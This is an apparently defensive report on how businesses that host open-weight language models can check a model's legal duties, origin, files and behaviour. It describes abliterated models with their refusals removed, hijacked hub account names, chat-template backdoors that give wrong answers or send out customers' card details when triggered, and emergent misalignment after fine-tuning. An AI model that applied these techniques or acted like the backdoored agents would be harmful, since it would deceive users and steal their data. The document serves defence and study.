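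A test that requires 90% acceptable answers on a random sample of 1,000 ordinary questions can detect common faults. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. But a model can pass with 100 bad answers, and the sample is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

US federal law has no equivalent. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers have new models checked before release. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the framework excludes open models, and no federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards. The report also describes the start-up Abliteration, which sells a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for work such as offensive hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American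 companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

Some states have gone further, but mainly in regulating developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also targets large developers. Such laws give an ordinary retailer running one of these models more information but don't require it to test the model.

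In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which told banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own. They expected the vendor to supply test results and explain the model's design, and the bank to validate the model for its own use, monitor its results and plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it.

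The supervisors had numerical models in mind, such as those that estimate credit losses, and a language model is much harder to validate. But the division of work between vendor and bank suits any host, because the bank starts its own testing from the vendor's evidence. Although the guidance was not law, banks tend to take it seriously because the supervisors can inspect them.

### What licences and cloud contracts change

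A host that downloads an open model usually gets only a licence. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache permit copying and modification but disclaim any warranty, so the host has no promise to enforce if the model turns out to be flawed.

Some developers restrict how their models may be used, but these restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Restrictions can still matter to a law-abiding host. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer normally keeps its duties under the AI Act when another firm builds its model into a product for the EU, unless the developer has expressly excluded the EU market. A European host that ignores such an exclusion may take on the developer's duties.

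A host that rents a model through a cloud provider has a contract with that provider, which is often the wrong company to ask when checking the model. The provider can answer questions about its servers but may know little more than the host about how the developer trained the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the host may have no contract with the developer or with whoever supplied the fine-tuning data.

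For high-risk systems, the AI Act tries to fill this gap by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Taken literally, the rule requires a retailer that downloads an open model to rank job applicants to have a written agreement with a developer that may never have heard of it. Schnurr finds the same difficulty with web services that an agent calls while running, since their operators may not know that the services are part of a high-risk system. The AI Office may publish standard contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

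A retailer and its software supplier can agree by contract who checks the model and who ultimately bears the cost, but the contract can't remove the retailer's liability to an injured customer. It can also leave the retailer worse off, because a small supplier may have the retailer waive its right to recover the compensation it pays. Before signing, the retailer should ask for the developer's test results, advance notice of any change to the model and permission to run its own tests. A large retailer will probably get more of this than a small one.

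### What a model hub owes

Model hubs distribute other people's work, including models deliberately made less safe. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. These tags mean somebody has removed the model's safeguards.

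Hugging Face bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A model without refusals may or may not have been made for those purposes. In early October the hub removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name, but left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which was available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated the two models differently. If it removed the first because of its name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a less explicit one.

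Under its policy for AI tools, the code-sharing site GitHub considers more evidence, including a project's configuration, the content of its documentation and the sites it links to. That makes renaming less useful, but somebody has to examine each case. Written policies are also a poor guide to what a hub removes in practice. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making sexual images of celebrities, which the hub's policy forbids.

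The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagree about how much harm these models do. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers mass distribution a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a removal tool called Heretic, says the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, is torn. The article also cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its safeguards were removed, complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

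A hub has responsibilities to the public, while the retailer has a narrower interest in knowing what it is downloading. The retailer is unlikely to install a model called "abliterated" by mistake. The greater risk is that it unknowingly installs a model derived from an abliterated one because the uploader left that word out of the name.

Hugging Face already provides some information of this kind. It works with the security firm Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by the Australian regulator eSafety. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes documentation of biases and intended uses for the most-downloaded models, and a button for reporting models. The code scan does not test how a model answers, and the documentation leaves out most of the site's two million models.

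As a next step, hubs could reasonably run a short set of harmful requests on popular derivatives and show each refusal rate beside that of the original model. This would expose many derivatives whose refusal behaviour had been removed without a label, at little cost per model, though it would not prove that a model is safe. No EU rule discussed here requires this. Under the Product Liability Directive, putting free software on an open repository does not count as supplying a product unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity. According to a European Parliament summary, online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them, so a hub that sells access to a model is probably more exposed to liability than one that only stores the files.

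### Who should carry the duty

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the firms that train general-purpose models from those that fine-tune them, build them into systems or use them. The retailer does all of these except the original training, which is one reason it is hard to say where its responsibility begins.

The best argument for putting the duty on developers is that they know what went into the model, and that one good test can serve everybody. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs €200,000 and 1,000 hosts use the model. A single evaluation by the developer costs €200 per host, but if each host has to repeat it, the total is €200 million, and most small hosts will do something cheaper or nothing. The developer can also fix flaws in the next version, whereas a host can usually only work around them.

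But a developer can't test for uses it doesn't know about. It doesn't know that the agent may grant refunds, or that half the retailer's customers write in Welsh. It also can't test changes someone makes after release, such as the compression that ruined some of the models Patodiya tested. The host also chooses the model's tools and earns money from the product. If developers were responsible for every use, some might stop publishing weights, and small hosts would lose the cheap models that made their products possible. Schnurr sees a similar danger in the AI Act's information-sharing rules, because suppliers that find them uncertain or excessive may keep their products out of high-risk fields.

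Small hosts have the weakest position under either arrangement. A firm with two programmers can't do a laboratory's work, and a duty it can't fulfil will mostly produce paperwork. But a small shop's agent can give the same dangerous advice as a large one's, so exempting small firms would make little sense to a customer who gets hurt. Scaling the duty to what the agent can do would be fairer. A small shop that can't afford much testing can still require a person to approve refunds.

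The most sensible division, close to the one the bank supervisors described, is for developers to test the general model and disclose the results, and for hosts to test their own changes and their own use. EU law already gives hosts much of the responsibility, at least for high-risk systems and injuries, but it doesn't guarantee them the evidence they need. The Commission could improve this without a new law by adding evaluation results to the list in Annex XII, which it has the power to amend. That would still leave out most open-weight models, whose developers are exempt from Annex XII.

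### Duties by party

| Party | What it must do | What is advised or left to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model (EU) | Give hosts basic documentation; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Giving hosts its test results |
| Developer of a free open-weight model without systemic risk (EU) | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Documentation for hosts |
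| Developer of a model with systemic risk (EU) | In addition to the general duties: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Giving hosts its test results |
| Host that modifies a model beyond the one-third limit (EU) | Document the changes and the new training data | Testing the modified model |
| Host as provider of a high-risk system (EU) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028: manage risks, meet accuracy and security requirements, pass a conformity assessment | Using the AI Office's standard contract terms, if it publishes them |
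| Host as deployer of a high-risk system (EU) | From the same dates: follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs, suspend and report | Testing the model itself |
| Host of another system, such as the retailer's agent (EU) | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; observe the bans; compensate for injuries under the liability directive | Testing the model in its own setting |
| Host serving the public in China | Meet the Interim Measures, with tests as set out in the national standard | Tests beyond the standard's question banks |
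| Ordinary host in the United States | No general federal duty to test | Testing; for banks, supervisors' guidance on validating purchased models |
| Cloud provider | What its contract promises; for high-risk systems in the EU, a written agreement on information and help | Passing on the developer's test results |
| Model hub | Obey the law on illegal content | Scanning files, labelling altered models, enforcing its own policy |

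## Checking where a model came from and whether its files are safe

A host can check a model's origin and files before anyone asks the model a question. This costs little compared with testing behaviour, and it can catch things that behavioural tests miss, such as a program that steals passwords while the model loads. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for the university's own projects, covers most of these steps:

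1. Identify the publisher.
2. Pin an exact version.
3. Compare the files' hashes with the published ones.
4. Verify the signature, if there is one.
5. Record the model's lineage, meaning the models and data it came from.
6. Scan the files.
7. Load them for the first time on an isolated machine.
8. Admit the model, quarantine it or reject it.

### The publisher and the version

Oxford's checklist recommends looking for a verified account with a history of legitimate work and checking that the publisher's own website matches the account. It warns against treating a high download count as evidence of safety.

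A trusted model name on Hugging Face may later come under someone else's control. Each name combines an account name and a model name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again. An attacker can then upload a harmful model under the old name, and every program that requests the model by name will download the attacker's version.

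If the organisation deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, which alerts somebody. Moving the models to a new account first is more dangerous, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same requests download the attacker's model without any interruption.

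Large cloud catalogues had the same weakness. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each catalogue, Unit 42 registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own computers, and deployed the model through the catalogue. Both times it gained control of the environment running the model. On Vertex AI that environment was a container with limited access, while on Azure it had the permissions of the customer's endpoint. The researchers removed the code after each demonstration. They also found reusable account names in Google's Kaggle catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects.

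Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

The remedy is to request one exact version. Every change to a model on Hugging Face has its own identifier, called a commit hash, and a program can specify this hash along with the model's name. An attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong files. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping an internal copy, which later changes on the hub can't affect. Corrections also stop arriving automatically, so the retailer needs someone to watch for them.

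### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given SHA-256 hash, and finding one by guessing would take around 2^256 attempts. So if the retailer's hash matches the published one, its copy is identical to the file the publisher hashed.

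Comparing a file's hash with the published one catches damaged downloads and tampering during transfer. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the page that lists the hashes. For example, someone who had taken over an abandoned account could publish correct hashes of harmful files. A match isn't evidence of quality either. The compressed coding models that Patodiya found useless would have passed, because they were exactly what their maker had produced.

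The retailer can also record the hashes when it tests the model and use them later to confirm that the files in production are the ones it tested.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature connects the files to an identity. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key, so a valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. The host still has to make sure that the public key belongs to the publisher, ideally by getting it from somewhere other than the model's page.

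OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this to whole model packages. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presented software that handles models of any format and size. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the procedure. The publisher hashes each file, including the configuration and tokenizer files, and signs a list of the hashes. The host verifies the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the list. Because one signature covers the whole list, combining the developer's signed weights with a different chat template causes a mismatch.

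Anyone who steals a publisher's long-lived private key can sign harmful models in the publisher's name. The standard therefore also supports Sigstore, a service that uses short-lived certificates tied to an identity. The host then decides which identities to trust.

Adoption of model signing has been uneven. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. A host may not check a model's signature even when it has one. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software compares checksums automatically, but verifying the signature is a separate step.

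The compressed (quantized) copies that most hosts run are a bigger gap. About 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face use the GGUF format, which stores weights, settings and template in one file. Fogel and colleagues found in 2026 that people redistribute these files without signatures or any record of how they made them. The developer's signature doesn't cover these copies, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hashes. CoSAI recommends that anyone who modifies a model sign the result and link it to the signed original. Until the volunteers who compress models do this, a retailer that wants an unbroken chain of signatures should download the signed original and compress it itself.

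A valid signature shows who published the weights but doesn't show how the model behaves. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign a backdoored model in good faith. An insider could also alter the weights between training and signing, which is why CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication.

The same limit applies to attestations, which are signed statements about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature proves that the publisher made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. CoSAI expects hosts to stop trusting publishers who make false claims, but somebody has to repeat the test to find out that a score is wrong.

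### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can look up which of its products contain it. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems. The entries fall into seven groups, covering the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for a model include its producer, version, hash, licence, known limitations and lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

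The list is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes the list's authors as saying that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" unless the user connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also updated the general rules for software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* notes that these rules also cover AI software and that organisations should request bills from their suppliers. A retailer that did so could find out whether two suppliers depend on the same model.

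An AI bill of materials can have every required field and still contain little of use. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* generated bills automatically from Hugging Face pages. All of them had the required fields, because those fields only identify the model and structure the document. The missing information, on datasets and limitations, belonged in fields that are not required. The study excluded models with 100 downloads or fewer, whose documentation may well be worse.

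### Testing whether one model comes from another

A bill of materials usually repeats what the uploader wrote about a model's parent. On Hugging Face, the field for the parent model is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found over 60% of models have no documented parent. Statistical tests can provide independent evidence of a model's parent, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the parent's structure in place.

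Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, make use of the fact that the order of the units inside a model is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the model gives the same answers as before. Two models trained separately have no reason to keep similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned copy retains its parent's order. The basic test measures how well two models match, shuffles one of them many times and measures again:

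p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original order, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests of unrelated models.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that realigns the units first. It recognised all the related pairs they tried, even after they had retrained entire layers, but it doesn't give an exact error probability.

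Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is designed for quick checks. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, taken from the same positions in every model, and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

A host that can reach a model only through an API needs a test based on outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a model and its suspected parent the same random beginnings of text and counts how often both continue with the same token. It also compares the model with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspected parent agrees with the model significantly more often than every control does, the test reports a relationship. *Provable Model Provenance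 Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models with several ancestors. Its method returns a set of candidates that should include all the true ancestors at least 95% of the time.

| Test | Needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic version | All the weights | 210 pairs of models with one architecture | Identified all 69 related pairs |
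| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 models with documented parents; 107 unrelated pairs | Found all 13 parents; no false matches |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs | Over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of reported relationships were real; found 80–90% of real ones |
| Qiu and colleagues | Outputs | Sets of 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors | Included both ancestors in 96% of cases; returned 2.1 candidates on average |

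The perfect scores come from small samples. Finding 13 parents out of 13 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 80%, and finding no false matches in 107 pairs is compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3%. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods fail to tell models apart in many situations. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on 29 pairs and lists larger models, merged models and deliberate evasion among the topics that need more study.

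Output tests can also wrongly indicate that one model was derived from another when the two were trained separately on similar data. For example, two medical models trained on much the same texts may agree often enough to appear related. Comparing a medical model only with general ones makes this error more likely, because medical models ordinarily agree with each other more than with general models.

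Weight tests miss distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, because no weights pass between the two. They would correctly identify the smaller R1 model that CrowdStrike tested as a descendant of Llama, but would miss its link to R1, even though it had picked up R1's biases.

The retailer can best use these tests to check whether a model comes from the base model its uploader claims. They are much less useful for detecting later changes to the model. If an uploader had removed a model's refusals without saying so, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool would probably still identify the correct base model, which might falsely reassure the retailer.

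### Files that run code

Some model files can take over a computer as soon as a program opens them. Pickle, a Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. The loading program follows these instructions, which can call almost any function on the machine. A harmful file can therefore copy passwords or install software before the model produces any output. For this reason, Oxford's checklist treats files ending in .pkl, .pt, .pth or .bin as higher risk.

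The safetensors format removes this danger from the weights. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions for the loading program to run.

That protection covers only the weight file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, point out that hubs mix weights with code, so a package with safe weights can still contain harmful Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs a package's Python files only if the host turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the library download and run the publisher's code without checking what it does. If the code is in a different repository from the weights, the host has to pin the version of both. If the retailer needs a model that requires this setting, a programmer should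 read the code first and keep a copy of the version they read.

Scanners inspect files without running them, looking for known malware or for calls to functions that start programs or open network connections. They can fail when they interpret a file differently from the program that loads it. An attacker may pack or damage a file so that the scanner stops early, while the loader still runs the harmful instructions at the beginning. A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions will also miss any that aren't on the list. Oxford's checklist recommends running a second scanner on pickle files and never loading a file with a detected payload, even if the publisher is credible. A clean scan is less reliable than a detection. Where the developer offers safetensors, using it is better than relying on a scanner.

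### Chat templates that pass the scans

Scanners also miss harmful content that contains no dangerous code. Fogel and colleagues planted backdoors in chat templates with fewer than ten added lines. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, these lines inserted a hidden instruction above the host's own.

In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the altered template hardly changed accuracy. The errors were hard to notice. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

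Another altered template targeted an online shopping agent and was triggered by words typical of a payment page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other trials, it didn't reach the checkout and sent nothing. The number of trials is small, but this matters less than it would for a subtle effect because the mechanism is simple.

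The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and none of its automated scans raised a warning. The scans look for malware, unsafe loading instructions and software vulnerabilities, while a poisoned template consists of ordinary text and conditional statements. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

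A host can protect itself by extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the developer's official one. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work on a large scale, because many people change templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every change. They suggest that platforms instead search for the typical structure of a backdoor, although an attacker could disguise it by encoding the trigger phrase.

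The objection about false alarms is much weaker for a host that runs one or two models. The retailer can read the few lines where the bundled template differs from the official one, or use the official one instead. The task may be manageable even for a hub. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about three months.

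### Loading the model in isolation

A host should assume that a model's files are harmful when loading them for the first time. Oxford's checklist recommends loading them on a disposable test machine with no production passwords, sensitive data or connection to internal systems. Blocking all outgoing connections would also have stopped Unit 42's demonstrations, because the code had to contact the researchers' computers before the researchers could take control.

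While the model loads, the host can watch for behaviour that loading weights doesn't require, such as starting other programs, writing to unexpected places or trying to connect to the internet. This can expose harmful code that a scanner missed. It would not have exposed the shopping agent's template, which did nothing unusual until a payment page appeared.

### Admitting, quarantining or rejecting

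Tan and colleagues propose combining these checks into a gate that every model must pass before entering a trusted environment. The publisher supplies signed claims about the training data, the code, the scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why.

In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub for fine-tuning. The package has no signature, and its format can run code on loading. The gate scans the files and inspects any embedded scripts. Because the evidence is incomplete, the gate quarantines the package and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the files to a safe format or obtaining proof of origin. If the company has an isolated test environment, it can load the model there. If the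 model then starts unexpected programs or tries to contact outside servers, the gate blocks it.

This case is hypothetical, and the paper reports no measurements of the gate. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on a simulated attack through a software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face and a set of backdoored models. Many of the components already exist, including Sigstore and the scanners, but how well the combination works is still unknown.

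One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will be just as important. Because so few models are signed, a strict gate could send almost every download to a person for review, and a person who sees the same warning every day will soon approve models without checking them. A planned count of how often users make exceptions to the rules should show whether this happens.

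Oxford's checklist is stricter in one respect. It tells users not to proceed unless they can trace where a model came from and what its developer trained it on. Applied literally, the second condition would exclude most open-weight models, whose documentation usually doesn't name the training data. A retailer could reasonably insist on the first condition and treat missing information about training as a reason for more thorough behavioural tests. Its rules might look like this:

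| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A hash or signature doesn't match | Reject |
| A scanner detects harmful code | Reject |
| The model contacts outside servers while loading | Reject |
| The weights are available only as pickle files | Quarantine; convert them on an isolated machine |
| The model needs its own Python code | Quarantine until a programmer has read it |
| The chat template differs from the official one | Quarantine; explain the difference or replace the template |
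| A lineage test contradicts the claimed parent | Quarantine; ask the publisher |
| There is no signature, but the account is the developer's own and everything else is in order | Admit; record the version and hashes |

None of these rules would stop a well-made backdoor in the weights. Tan and colleagues accept that inspecting files cannot fully detect one, so admitting a model should only clear it for further testing.

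Oxford's checklist includes recording the owner, approved use, exact version and next review date of each model that goes into service. If someone later finds a flaw in a model, the retailer can look up where it is running instead of searching every system.

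## Checking the model after fine-tuning, compression and installation

After a model passes the checks on its origin and files, the retailer fine-tunes it on support conversations, compresses the result to 4 bits per weight and loads it into serving software that the developer may never have tried. Any of these steps can change the model's answers, so the developer's published scores, measured before these steps, may not apply to the model users get.

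The simplest way to find such changes is to ask the original and altered models the same questions. The retailer should keep the original checkpoint as a reference and run it with the developer's recommended settings. Before comparing the models, it should confirm that the original reproduces one or two published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Repeating the comparison after each step also shows which step caused a difference.

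### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights, and a host's data rarely contain anything that would preserve the refusals. In the retailer's support conversations, staff nearly always do what the customer asks, so training on them teaches the model to comply.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from under 1% to about 16% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, and from about 6% to about 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data reduced this increase but did not eliminate it.

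Those models are long out of date, but Tse and colleagues still listed the problem among the risks of open-weight models in 2026. The retailer can measure the loss in its own model by putting a few hundred harmful requests to it before and after fine-tuning. It should also include some harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a wasps' nest, because a model that has learned to refuse more may refuse these too.

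### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some gave malicious advice, and others said that AI should enslave humans.

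The researchers also trained a model on similar insecure code, except that the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Apparently the model learns something from the intention the examples imply, so a host can't judge its training data only by checking whether each answer is technically correct.

The retailer's old conversations might include some in which staff talked customers out of refunds they were owed. Nobody has shown that a few such examples would make a shop assistant malicious, and in the experiment every example was bad. But removing them takes little effort, and the retailer wouldn't want the model to copy them anyway. After fine-tuning, the retailer should ask the model open questions both with and without the shop's standing instructions, since conditional misalignment may appear only in a context that resembles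 the training data.

### Models with refusals removed on purpose

Some people remove refusals deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says that a few dozen training examples can, within minutes, undo even fine-tuning meant to resist tampering. In the institute's joint research, leaving harmful material out of the original training data worked more than ten times better against hostile fine-tuning, since a model can't easily provide information it never learned. But hosts can rarely choose a model on this basis because developers disclose little about how they filter their data.

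A lineage test won't identify such a model if the uploader has left off the label, but comparing refusals will do so quickly because the effect is so large. If the developer's official copy refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and the downloaded copy refuses 3, the retailer doesn't need a larger sample.

### What quantization changes

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Compression methods compensate for this partly by giving each small group of weights its own scale, so that the 16 values cover that group's range. Each weight is still slightly wrong, and the errors add up over billions of weights.

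Average scores usually hold up when a model is compressed to as few as 4 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, largely kept their accuracy. At 3 bits, accuracy fell and the reasoning grew longer, by 32% in one of the milder cases, so generating the extra text may use up part of what a host saves through compression. All the models in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) collapsed at 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested three models on using tools in Polish, also found a sharp drop in performance at 2 bits. One model with 7 billion parameters performed about equally well from 8 bits down to 3.

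As compression increases, accuracy falls earlier in small models and on hard tasks. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests when compressed to 4 bits, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family lost far more on competition mathematics. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A retailer that tests its compressed model only on easy questions may therefore not notice that it handles difficult complaints worse.

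An agent can get worse while its overall score stays the same. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested agents that deal with a simulated customer over several turns. After 4-bit compression, 38.3% of one agent's tool calls named a tool it didn't have, up from 19.5%. Agents can often recover from a failed call, which helps explain why the final score didn't reflect the damage. The uncompressed agent had already invented nearly all of these tools, so the retailer can find most of them by testing the original. Not every model in the study was affected.

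*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that coding agents compressed to 4 bits could keep their accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on tool use but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to refusals. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical requests that they should refuse. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the others, but at 4 bits its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The choice of model mattered much more, since refusal rates before compression ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Compression can also strengthen refusals, as it sometimes did in earlier work cited in *Silent Alarm* (2026).

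Some of these changes cancel out in an average. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13% to 21% of answers on three bias tests flipped after compression, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Models were about as likely to become less biased as more biased. A host that looks only at the overall score would miss these changes, which might affect the answers its customers get.

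### How serving software changes the answers

The same weights can behave differently under different serving software, because that software formats the conversation, chooses each token and interprets the tool calls. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the widely used serving program vLLM, describes a severe case in which no attacker had altered the template. The model was Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the vLLM installation produced 218.

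The author found three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model carried on with the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes only settings that a template openly declares, and Kimi's hadn't declared this one.
- Where an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. The template then printed the list's program code into the conversation.
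- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly wrong format, and vLLM's parser threw the whole call away.

After corrections, valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed. In many of the failures, the model had called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that stops the model from naming tools that aren't permitted, which vLLM lacked at the time. A host that relied on Moonshot's published results would have assumed it had this protection, which doesn't come with the weights.

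Sampling settings are another common cause. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks a token based on these probabilities. The temperature setting determines how often it picks less likely tokens, and a setting called top-p excludes the least likely ones. When users reported strange scores for a later Kimi model, Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong settings.

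Even with the right settings, rounding can change a model's results. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once. The difference usually doesn't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the software picks, which may change everything after it. Pape and colleagues found that one small reasoning model gave a different final answer on 27% of school mathematics problems when they ran it on Ollama instead of the reference software. They attribute such differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that a host can correct.

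### Three faults at Anthropic

A host with far more resources than the retailer can miss serving faults for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why its Claude models gave worse answers that August and early September even though Anthropic had not changed the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

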